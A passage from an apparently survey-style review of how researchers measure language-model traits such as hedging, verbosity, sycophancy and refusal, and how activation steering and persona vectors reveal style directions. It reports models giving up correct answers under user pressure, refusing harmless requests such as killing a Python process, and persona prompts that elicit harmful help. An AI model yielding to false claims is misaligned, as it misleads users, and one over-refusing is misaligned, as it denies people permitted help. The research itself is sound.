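To avoid this cost, Paech and colleagues developed final token preference optimization (FTPO), which trains the model on the program's corrections. Each training example contains the text up to the banned pattern, the rejected token and several plausible alternatives. Training minimizes

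L = L_pref + λ₁L_target + λ₂L_other

The first term raises the scores of the alternatives until they exceed the rejected token's score by a set margin, then switches off. The second term loosely ties the scores of the alternatives and the rejected token to their original values, and the third ties the scores of the rest of the vocabulary more strictly. The table compares FTPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, on Gemma 3 12B.

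| Method and number of banned patterns | Reduction in banned patterns | Writing quality (of 100) | Vocabulary variety (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| original model | | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

FTPO did less well on Llama 3.3 70B, with a reduction of 66%. The quality scores come from GPT-5, which Shaib and colleagues found to be no better than chance at recognizing what people call slop. The scores are therefore better evidence that the text stayed coherent than that people would enjoy it more.

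Developers can also replace the whole model. According to Wu and colleagues, Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a less repetitive version three days after its release and kept the name.

### What takes the place of a banned word

A reduction in banned patterns doesn't show what a model writes instead. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied this with 44,782 stories by 20 models, counting variants such as versions that take images. Each story in the main experiment had to include five things, which the model received as pictures or as a list of words. The researchers measured repetition as

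SR = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of named characters and cᵢ is the number with name i. SR is the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name. If ten characters include four Elaras, two Leos and four with unique names, it is (12 + 2)/90, or .16. Because the formula needs no list of overused names, it also counts new favorites.

In one test, the researchers told each model not to use its 20 most frequent names. The counts below come from about 200 stories per model in each condition.

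| Model | Top name before the ban | Top name after | SR before | SR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Elara (74) | Zog (30) | .151 | .040 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Tiber (68) | Hemlock (44) | .091 | .030 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Elias (30) | Veyra (42) | .032 | .017 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Abenteurer (4) | Zorvath (78) | .028 | .081 |

Llama rarely named its characters before the ban ("Abenteurer" is German for "adventurer"), but afterwards it used the same few invented names again and again. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call such substitution the balloon effect. On average across the other 19 models, the part of SR due to the usual favorites fell from .070 to .002, while the part due to other names rose from .002 to .014, so new favorites replaced only about 18% of the repetition that the ban removed. The paper's conclusion that fixed bans merely displace repetition is therefore too strong.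 But the new names were less natural. In English stories, the share that appeared in an official register of names fell from 52% to 20%.

A general instruction to avoid clichéd names had no reliable effect on SR. The most common Spanish sentence opening within stories appeared in the output of all 20 models. In one setting, the anti-cliché instruction raised the share of a repeated opening from 32.5% to 53.8%, but a single case doesn't show that such an increase is typical.

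The most effective remedy was asking the model for alternative names. The model wrote a story with placeholders for the names, then proposed five sets of names and estimated how probable each set was. A program chose the most probable set in which each name belonged to fewer than 2% of earlier characters. Average SR fell from .073 to .004, or to .008 when the program ignored earlier use. Filling the placeholders with a single set of names worked less well, and "Elara" remained the most common name for 8 of 19 models. Some of the new variety was superficial, since "Kaelen Voss" and "Kaelen Thorne" counted as different names. Based on first names alone, SR with the full method was .010.

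The models can evidently produce many names but return to a few when they write a story directly. This suggests that the stable trait may be a narrow range of default choices, while particular names such as "Elara" or "Hemlock" are temporary. If so, the models that repeat names most before a ban should also repeat names most after it. The published figures largely support this, with a rank correlation of about .6 across the 19 models that regularly name their characters and .4 when Llama is included. However, several of the 19 are variants of the same model, and each figure comes from a single run.

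The range of choice also depends on the task. For Qwen 3.5 9B, SR was .135 when the model received the five things as words and .014 when it received them as pictures. Mozo Quesada and colleagues have not shown that a model with few favorite names also has few plots or metaphors. A narrow range can't explain every tic, either. OpenAI's models mentioned goblins because of a particular reward, and a general measure of repetition would not have revealed that cause.

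## Hedging, verbosity, deference and refusal in dedicated tests

A dedicated test uses prompts written to bring out a particular trait, whereas counting words works on any text. The four traits researchers most often propose for such tests are hedging, verbosity, deference and refusal. Each name covers at least two behaviors, and the examples below separate some of them. The questions about Jupiter and Python come from published tests, and the others are invented.

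| Behavior | Prompt | High-scoring answer | Low-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | When was the Great Fire of London? | "Probably 1666, though I could be wrong." | "1666." |
| Needless length | What is the largest planet in our solar system? | Jupiter, with its diameter, mass and storms | "Jupiter." |
| Yielding to a mistaken claim | After a correct answer of "Canberra", the user insists that Australia's capital is Sydney | "You're right, it's Sydney." | "It's Canberra. Sydney is the largest city." |
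| Withholding judgment | Should my town ban cars from its center? | "That depends on what residents value." | "Yes, I think it should." |
| Refusing a harmful request | Write a message that will scare my ex into coming back | "I won't write that." | The threatening message |
| Refusing a harmless request | How do I kill a Python process? | "I can't help with harming living beings." | The command that stops the program |

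### Hedging and calibrated confidence

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a statement, and the simplest score is the number of hedges per 1,000 words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts words such as "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear" and all forms of "seem" and "appear", unless one of the three preceding words is a negation. It counts "clearly", "definitely" and similar words separately, so a model that uses many of both kinds doesn't look neutral.

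A count can't show whether the doubt was warranted. A model that is right half the time should hedge more than one that is right nine times in ten. Calibration is the match between the confidence a model expresses and its accuracy. To measure it, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked people how confident various hedged sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. They trained a small program to predict these ratings, with a typical error of about 7 points. The program then converted models' answers to factual questions into confidence scores. After sorting the answers into groups by confidence, the researchers calculated the expected calibration error:

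ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and n is the total. Suppose 60 of 100 answers sound 90% confident, but 60% of them are right. The other 40 sound 50% confident, and 45% of them are right. The error is .6 × .3 + .4 × .05, or .20. The table shows results for three models on three sets of questions.

| Model | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
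| GPT-5 mini | .48 | .25 | .29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | .66 | .27 | .27 |
| Qwen3 235B | .30 | .30 | .33 |

Qwen3 had the smallest calibration error on SimpleQA and the largest on the other two sets. The sets differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 mini, for example, answered about 20% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and nearly 60% of NQ-Open's. A model that always sounds equally sure will look well calibrated on any set where its accuracy happens to match the confidence it expresses, so a low error on one set is weak evidence of a trait. Telling the models to hedge when unsure reduced the error in all nine cases.

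### Length, needless length and additions

A word count measures total length. Needless length is how much longer an answer is than the shortest one that would do. Unrequested additions are specific extras, such as disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help.

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured needless length in 76 models. They wrote 304 prompts that need only a short answer, unlike many of the Chatbot Arena prompts on which voters favored longer answers. For each prompt they also wrote a minimal sufficient answer. The score is

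max(0, L − B)

where L is the length of the model's answer in characters and B that of the minimal one. On the planet question, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered in one word, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 all added facts about Jupiter. The researchers took each model's median score for three kinds of prompt and averaged the medians. The following four models are among the ten with the lowest averages.

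| Model | Unclear input, such as "help" | Short factual question | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 | 70 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30 | 42 | 155 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 87 |

The last three models have similar averages, but each is wordy on a different kind of prompt. Looking only at the top ten exaggerates such contrasts, because a model that is wordy on all three kinds could not rank that high. Newer models were slightly wordier (r = .21 across 57 models), but the sample is too small to rule out a true correlation of zero.

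The score is the same for a disclaimer and a useful explanation of equal length, so additions such as disclaimers need to be counted separately. Across the ten models that Findeis and colleagues compared with GPT-4o, verbosity and follow-up questions correlate at −.31. Ten models are too few to establish a negative relation, but total length is evidently a poor substitute for counting additions.

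### Yielding to the user and withholding judgment

Sycophancy in the narrow sense means giving up a correct answer because the user objects. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures it as the share of initially correct answers that become wrong under pressure, a rule taken from the SycEval benchmark. The rule leaves out changes from wrong to right, which are often good corrections. This matters because *PARROT* (2025) notes that SycEval found an overall sycophancy rate of about 58% and that most of those changes were improvements.

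A model's rate of withholding judgment is how often it declines to give an opinion when asked for one. *MillStone* (2025) asked models about roughly a hundred controversial issues, and most models almost never declined (0.2% on average). For example, Llama 3.1 8B always supported keeping the US penny, while seven other models overwhelmingly supported abolishing it.

Sycophancy and reticence can both be called deference, but they can have opposite effects on a test score. If a user argues for banning cars and asks whether the model agrees, a sycophantic model says yes and a reticent one takes no side. On a test that counts agreement, the reticent model scores zero. If the two behaviors were averaged, a model that always yields to the user and never withholds its opinion would get the same score as one that never yields and always withholds. Contreras's Deference factor was meant to capture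 reticence, so it shouldn't be expected to predict sycophancy.

*SWAY* (2026) compares the sycophancy of six models on accounts of personal conflicts from Reddit, varying the grammar of the user's message and how firmly the wording commits the user to a view. With plain statements of medium commitment, Mistral scored .68, Llama .64, Gemma .42 and the three Claude models .20 to .21. The models kept roughly the same order across wordings, but their scores changed greatly. In 11 of 12 conditions, Mistral, Llama and Gemma were all more sycophantic than every Claude model. The exception was imperatives of high commitment, where Claude Opus scored .51 and Gemma .49. With questions of high commitment, Opus scored only .003.

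A broader notion, social sycophancy, includes praise, reassurance and indirectness. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) shows that measures of social sycophancy partly capture good manners. In the paper's example, a user likes a poem that the model would judge to be bad. The model can say "I can understand why you like the poem" before either honest criticism or false praise, and only the false praise contradicts its judgment.

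They tested this on Reddit posts where, according to the top comment, the poster had behaved badly. A model rewrote these comments to be more receptive, meaning more engaged with the poster's perspective. The rewritten comments kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored much higher on social sycophancy. In an experiment, 200 people rated receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. For comments by models, the gain was only 0.13 points. Training a model to score low on social sycophancy might therefore make it ruder without making it more independent.

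### Why one refusal rate is not enough

A test set usually contains both harmful and harmless requests. If π is the share of harmful ones, the overall refusal rate is

R = πH + (1 − π)F

where H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones. Suppose that model A refuses 90% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests, while model B refuses half of each. With equal numbers of both kinds, both models have a refusal rate of 50%. If only a tenth of the requests are harmful, A's rate is 18% and B's is still 50%. The difference H − F, known as Youden's J, is .8 for A and 0 for B in either set.

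Real models show the same problem. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models sets of three protein-design tasks that differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but was the best at distinguishing the dangerous targets from the benign ones (J = .787). Of the refusals by Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same safety-policy code, which suggests that a filter in the company's service, not the model, produced them. Researchers who test a model through the service can't attribute such refusals to the model's own character.

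*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 open models. The table shows results for four of them on OR-Bench, a prompt set with many harmless requests that look risky.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests with an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
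| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The two error rates correlated at only −.03 across the models, but this result depends on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both. Without it, the published figures, which cover 22 models, give a correlation of −.38. The two judges also agreed poorly on which answers were unsafe (r = .36), and such noise weakens any correlation. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore go too far when they conclude that the two error rates are independent. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier study of 32 models in which safer models refused more harmless requests. Caution probably raises refusals of both harmful and harmless requests to some extent, but a model can avoid both errors, as Qwen2.5 did.

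### How models refuse

Two models that refuse equally often may refuse in different ways. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, counting reasoning modes separately. Their taxonomy has three layers: whether the answer delivers what the user wanted, what reason it gives if it doesn't, and how it words the refusal. GPT-5.5 labeled the 3,200 answers. Its labels had agreed well with human labels on the first two layers in a sample of 100 (kappa .86 for each).

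The models refused 77% of the time and complied at least partly 21% of the time, while safety filters blocked the remaining requests. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none, 6% referred to the model's rules and 1% claimed inability. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, Llama 3.1 8B in 77% and Llama 3.1 70B in 68%. GPT-4o and the two Llama models are the oldest in the comparison, so part of the apparent difference between model families is a difference in age. Later GPT models moved toward making moral judgments and suggesting alternatives. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, and those from early 2026 in 0% to 4%.

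Model size had no consistent effect on the wording of refusals. The two Llama models worded theirs almost identically, but apologies rose from 14% in Qwen3 8B to 61% in Qwen3 32B. Refusal wording was very repeatable. When the researchers collected new answers from 13 models to a partly different set of requests, the new wording profiles correlated at .98 with the original ones.

The taxonomy includes hedges that soften the refusal itself, such as "I don't think I can do this". A phrase like "this could cause harm" doesn't count. GPT-5.5 found no hedges in any model's refusals. Human annotators also found none in the 77 refusals they checked, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Because they found no examples, nobody has shown that GPT-5.5 would recognize a hedge if one occurred.

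### Choices between conflicting principles

Designers of refusal tests usually assume that each request has a right response. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for requests on which reasonable principles conflict. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had Claude and o3 models write requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one request, the user wants a paragraph, without caveats, telling the company's board that cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs. A model has to choose between following that instruction exactly and protecting the business.

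Twelve models answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favoring it) and placed the twelve answers on it. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement on each request as the standard deviation of the scores, taking the larger of the two values' results. If six models score 5 and six score 2, the disagreement is 1.5, the threshold for a high-disagreement case. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests.

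In a varied selection of these cases, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. OpenAI models more often favored efficiency and professional excellence, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 more often favored emotional depth and critical thinking. Models differed by a factor of up to 4.5 on business effectiveness, but those differences did not group models by company. OpenAI's o3 refused outright most often, while Claude models usually explained their refusals, as Claude Opus 4.6 later did in the study by Li and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with less than 10% of the requests.

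That figure covers only requests chosen because models disagreed about them, and ordinary requests would produce far fewer refusals. The sample included five models each from Anthropic and OpenAI but only one each from Google and xAI, so it can't show whether the Gemini and Grok results hold for other models in those families. Claude 4 Opus also wrote the scales, scored the answers and named the values that each model expressed. If it recognizes ethical responsibility most readily in a style like its own, the difference between the families will look larger than it is.

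Some requests also tested whether models withhold judgment. When an undecided voter demanded to know whom to vote for, GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris.

### Do the scores hold across topics, languages and system prompts?

Refusal of harmless requests has the best evidence of consistency across topics. In Al Hasan and Biswas's data, models' refusal rankings on OR-Bench had a rank correlation of .76 with those on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, and .82 with those on statements about social groups. The two judges also agreed almost perfectly on these refusals (r = .99). Stability within model families is less certain than Al Hasan and Biswas suggest, since refusal rates on OR-Bench among Llama models ranged from 11.1% for Llama 3 8B to 0.3% for Llama 3.3 70B.

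System prompts, the developer's standing instructions to a model, can change refusal rates a great deal. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on five models. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the others, but the ranking of the companies stayed the same. Al Hasan and Biswas used only English prompts, so their study offers no evidence about other languages.

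*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) examines sycophancy in six languages and separates yielding on questions the model can answer from yielding out of ignorance. Models tended to yield more in the languages in which they knew more, but a fuller statistical analysis gave little support for this pattern. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave small models personas that differed in agreeableness, and the effect varied by model. More agreeable personas were much more sycophantic in OLMo 3 7B (r = .85) but somewhat less sycophantic in Yi 6B (r = −.29). *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that sycophancy can also differ between a company's app and its programming interface.

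The evidence for the other two traits is thinner. Borisov and colleagues tested verbosity only in English and without a system prompt. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends research on overconfidence beyond English, but a model's hedging may also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Artificial Impressions* (2025), Deas and McKeown found that three small models' internal impressions of a prompt author's warmth or competence predicted how much the models hedged.

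### Four dimensions, or another number?

None of these tests scored all four traits on the same models, so their data can't show how many dimensions there are. Studies rarely combine even closely related measures. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) notes that hedging, stated confidence and declining to answer have generally been studied separately. According to *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), no earlier work had measured the correlation between hedges and how elaborate the surrounding text is.

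The strongest sign that two of these traits might be one is that verbosity and confidence correlate at .92 across the ten models Findeis and colleagues scored, which would mean that wordier models hedge less. But the same judge scored both traits and may have mistaken length for confidence, and a second judge did not confirm the differences in confidence between model families. Counting hedges and words in the same answers would show whether longer answers really contain less hedging.

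Measures of hedging and social sycophancy overlap. Isley and colleagues found a correlation of .64 between social sycophancy and receptiveness, and hedges are one of the features that make an answer count as receptive. But the correlation is across individual answers, so it doesn't show that models that hedge more also yield more to false claims.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) provides the closest evidence on how length relates to yielding. It examined models that process images as well as text. The length of a model's reasoning was only weakly related to sycophancy, and the direction varied between models. Reasoning is separate from the answer a user sees, so the relation between needless length and yielding remains untested.

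Models may hedge instead of refusing. Li and colleagues found no hedged refusals, while Weidener and colleagues found that 9 of 18 models often gave hedged, partial help with the most dangerous targets. A model could therefore refuse less often by hedging more, but neither study reports a correlation between hedging and refusal across models. These tests also provide no correlation between refusal and either needless length or yielding. Contreras's questionnaire linked Deference to Guardedness, but only in self-reports.

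There is better evidence for splitting the traits than for merging them. *PARROT* reports that the four parts of the benchmark Syco-bench correlate with one another at less than .3. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes three of them: adopting the user's position, favoring an idea because it is the user's, and accepting delusional statements. Low correlations can also come from unreliable tests, so they don't prove the behaviors are separate.

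By contrast, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found a general factor in human ratings of conversations, along with narrower ones. But the researchers had instructed some models to be highly sycophantic, which would make several signs of sycophancy rise together. Models without such instructions may not show the same pattern.

A better test would run separate measures of hedging, calibration, needless length, additions, yielding, reticence and both kinds of refusal on the same set of at least fifty models. Most of these could be scored with counts and answer keys, so that a single judge's bias could not create the correlations among them.

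## Style and character directions inside models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from what models write. Researchers who have a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can also examine and change the calculations that produce the text.

### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, often thousands, for every token. Researchers call these numbers activations and treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the points for formal answers tend to lie apart from those for informal ones, the line from the informal group to the formal group is a direction for formality.

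Suppose a list had only two numbers, and that formal answers averaged (3, 1) and informal ones (1, 2). The difference is (2, −1), and dividing it by its length, √5, gives the direction v. An answer's position along v is its first number times v's first number, plus its second number times v's second number. This is 2.24 for the formal average and 0 for the informal one. An answer at (2, 1) has a position of 1.34, which is 60% of the way from informal to formal.

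Researchers can also steer a model by adding a multiple of v to its activations h while it writes:

h′ = h + αv

If v influences formality, a positive α should make the text more formal and a negative α less so.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Each later direction is at right angles to the earlier ones and covers as much of the remaining variation as possible. PCA summarizes all the variation in the measures, while factor analysis explains only the variation they share, as *From raw data to a score* explains. Principal components are usually unrotated, so a single component can mix several styles.

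### Axes in repeated answers to one prompt

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, looked for style directions without naming any style beforehand. They tested four small open models on 20 writing prompts, one at a time:

1. The model answers the prompt 30 times, at a temperature high enough to make the answers differ.
2. A program averages the activations in the second-to-last layer over each answer, which gives 30 points.
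3. PCA finds the two directions along which these points vary most.
4. The model answers again while the program steers it toward each end of each direction.
5. Llama 3 8B reads the texts from the two ends and names the main difference in one word.

One prompt was to write a message celebrating a project launch. Steering one way along the direction labeled "Formality" produced "Hey Team!", and steering the other way produced "Greetings esteemed colleagues".

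Eight people listed up to five style controls they would want for each prompt, which gave 245 different requests. A label matched a request if a program scored their similarity in meaning at .65 or higher, so "snarkiness" could match "sarcasm". For Qwen3.5-4B, the best model, 72.8% of the labels matched a request (precision). On average, the labels covered 43.6% of each person's requests for a prompt (recall). Recall could not exceed 51.7%, because the method names two axes per prompt and people made 3.9 requests on average.

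The precision depends on how loosely labels and requests may match. In a single run with 62.5% precision, raising the matching threshold to .85 reduced it to 35%, and requiring exact matches reduced it to 25%. Labels also had many requests to match, since eight people averaging 3.9 requests each made about 31 per prompt, including repeats. A program that always output "formality" might do well, but Mallavarapu and Gu did not test one. They did apply PCA to general-purpose numerical representations of the texts instead of the model's activations, and precision was only 38.4%.

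For DeepSeek-7B-Chat, precision fell to 35.3%. Its two main axes mostly reflected structure and formatting, which Mallavarapu and Gu tentatively attribute to training that stressed strict formats. Style may have appeared in later components, which they did not examine. A formatting axis counted as an error because they had asked people for stylistic controls. But chatbots also differ in formatting, so such an axis could still be useful for trait research.

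More seriously, the method finds only styles that vary from one answer to the next. If a model opens all 30 answers with praise, the amount of praise may hardly vary, and then no axis for it will appear, even though the habit could be one of the model's most stable traits.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) varied models' behavior by giving them roles to play. They used three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and 275 roles, including "consultant", "jester" and "ghost". For each role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. They used a model judge to remove answers that did not express the role. They then averaged the middle-layer activations for each role, keeping full and partial role-play separate, and ran PCA on the resulting 377 to 463 averages per model.

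The first component ran from characters such as "bard" and "ghost" to roles such as "reviewer" and "consultant". Each model's default assistant lay almost at the consultant end of this component, but well inside the range on the next nine. The researchers compared models by correlating the roles' positions on each component.

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above .92 | above .92 |
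| 2 | .89 | below .61 |
| 3 | .56 | near 0 |

They then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation in default answers minus the average in fully role-played ones. It points in a similar direction to the first component (cosine similarity above .71 in the middle layer, where 1 means the same direction).

The first component depends partly on the list of roles. If the list mixes office jobs with mythical beings, a large difference between the two is likely. With another set of personas, *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) found a first component that ran between refusal and frustration. When Lu and colleagues replaced the roles with 240 traits, the first component ran from "calm" and "methodical" to "bitter" and "flippant". This result supports their interpretation, but the component also resembles the general scale from good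 to bad in human trait ratings.

The researchers tested this more directly by steering the models. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. The researchers also used 1,100 prompts that assign a persona to obtain harmful help. These prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time without steering, and significantly less often when the researchers steered the models toward the assistant end.

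Constant steering also affects answers that need no correction, so the researchers developed activation capping, which acts only when a model moves too far from its default:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v, which raises the position to 5. If the position is already 5 or higher, the formula changes nothing. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests.

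A model's position on this axis is more like a temporary state than a trait. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to their default when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The user's latest message predicted a large part of the variation in position (R² of .53 to .77). How easily a model drifts could be a trait, but establishing that would require testing many more models.

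The axis seems to draw on characters that models learn before post-training. Base Gemma had nearly the same first component as the tuned version (cosine similarity .93), but Lu and colleagues had given both versions the tuned model's answers to read, which makes agreement more likely. Steering base models is better evidence. Base models steered toward the assistant end more often completed "My job is to" with supportive and professional work, such as a therapist's or consultant's.

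The 275 roles are also not equivalent to 275 independent subjects. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to study four roles played by Gemma 3 4B. The roles kept a core of features associated with the default assistant, while characters in stories the model wrote did not.

### An audit of traits chosen in advance

A persona vector is a direction for a trait that researchers named beforehand. The method in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) starts with a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and generates prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers, and steering the model with it tests whether it affects behavior.

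In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied this method to 53 traits taken from research on therapy, personality, teaching and AI agents. They tested Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b, and also used gpt-oss-20b to score how strongly each answer expressed a trait, from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added at most 10 points. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. It was intractable if it started below 70 and gained less than 10 points, or if the method could not produce a usable vector for it. Their table lists "evil", which gpt-oss-20b refused to portray, as intractable.

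| Traits | Qwen3 8B: natural, steerable, intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural, steerable, intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist (17) | 6, 10, 1 | 6, 10, 1 |
| General (19) | 3, 16, 0 | 7, 7, 5 |
| Primary teacher (8) | 6, 2, 0 | 7, 1, 0 |
| Agent (9) | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 |

Both models expressed empathy, trustworthiness, patience and all nine agent traits, such as curiosity and resourcefulness, by default, and Qwen was also loquacious. Exaggeration, sycophancy and hallucination were weak by default but easy to amplify. For "evil", the researchers extracted a vector from a version of gpt-oss-20b that someone had retrained to put completing tasks above honesty and consent. Steering the original model with this vector raised its evil score as high as 62. So a trait can be intractable because the model refuses to supply examples, even if a direction for it exists.

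Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly amplifies departures from a model's defaults. The scoring makes this result partly inevitable, since a trait that starts at 95 can gain only 5 points. The agent results are also weaker evidence about behavior than they seem, because they are self-reports. The prompts describe a situation and ask questions such as "How would you proceed?"

The labels also depend little on activations. A simpler procedure that used a judge's score of the model's unsteered answers and checked whether the model refused to supply examples gave the same label for 92.5% of Qwen's traits and 88.5% of those tested in gpt-oss-20b.

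### Steering as a test of cause

Steering can help to show whether correlated traits share a cause, which the correlations alone can't. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) examined models' tendency to follow wrong answers attributed to a verified source. In four of five model families, removing the direction for this tendency reduced it by 14.6 to 52.8 percentage points. Removing the Assistant Axis had little effect. Deference to sources therefore doesn't seem to be a by-product of the assistant character.

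Steering can also suggest that traits with different names share one dimension. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for five traits of agents and concluded that the vectors mostly affect one dimension, agency. However, the measures of autonomy and deference were both based on how often the model asked the user for input, so they had to move in opposite directions. Separately constructed measures of tool use and risk showed the same pattern, which is better evidence for a single dimension.

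A causal test needs controls, because any large change to activations may alter the output. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compared directions for 20 modes of behavior with random directions of the same size. The matching direction changed the target behavior over an average range of 77.9, compared with 9.1 for a random direction. But directions for other, unaligned modes produced a range of 36.0, so beating a random direction doesn't prove that a vector is specific to one trait. Zeng and colleagues used no random vectors and acknowledge that their results can't separate specific from general effects.

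A vector may also work less well outside the setting that produced it. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models represent the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the persona they have adopted.

### Variation within a model and between models

Steering can show that a direction influences one model's behavior, but not that models differ along it. If y is the style of answer i by model m on some common set of measures, then

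yₘᵢ = μ + aₘ + eₘᵢ

where μ is the average over all models, aₘ is the model's lasting difference from that average, and eₘᵢ is the variation among its own answers. Trait dimensions describe aₘ. Repeated sampling and role-play within one model reveal the structure of eₘᵢ, which can be quite different.

Suppose that each of three models becomes more formal when it writes at length, but the model with the most formal answers on average is also the tersest. PCA within any one model would find an axis from short and casual to long and formal, but comparing the models' averages would give an axis from long and casual to short and formal. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes research that found a similar mismatch in people. More fearful people showed more avoidance, but the relation within individuals varied, and a few people avoided less when they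 were more afraid.

Activations are hard to compare directly across models because they are lists of numbers that differ in length and in what each number represents. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) instead described each direction by its similarity to a model's activations on 300 fixed prompts. For ten preset directions, including refusal and sycophancy, the average similarity was .79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only .19 between Gemma and those four. These figures are somewhat inflated because Kim and Han chose the layers that maximized similarity across families. Even a shared direction doesn't show which of two models is more sycophantic, because equal positions along it need not mean equal behavior.

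Lu and colleagues came closer to comparing models by listing the traits most similar to each default assistant. Gemma's list included "calm" and "methodical", Qwen's "pensive" and "educational", and Llama's "patient" and "diplomatic". But three models can differ along at most two independent dimensions, and all three are older models without reasoning enabled. The weights of Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's main models are not public, so outside researchers can't add them to the sample.

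One way around this is to have a single open model read answers from many others, as Jiang and colleagues did, and to compare the reader's average activations for each model's answers. But the directions would describe how the reader represents the other models' text, so steering the reader could not show what causes the other models to write as they do.
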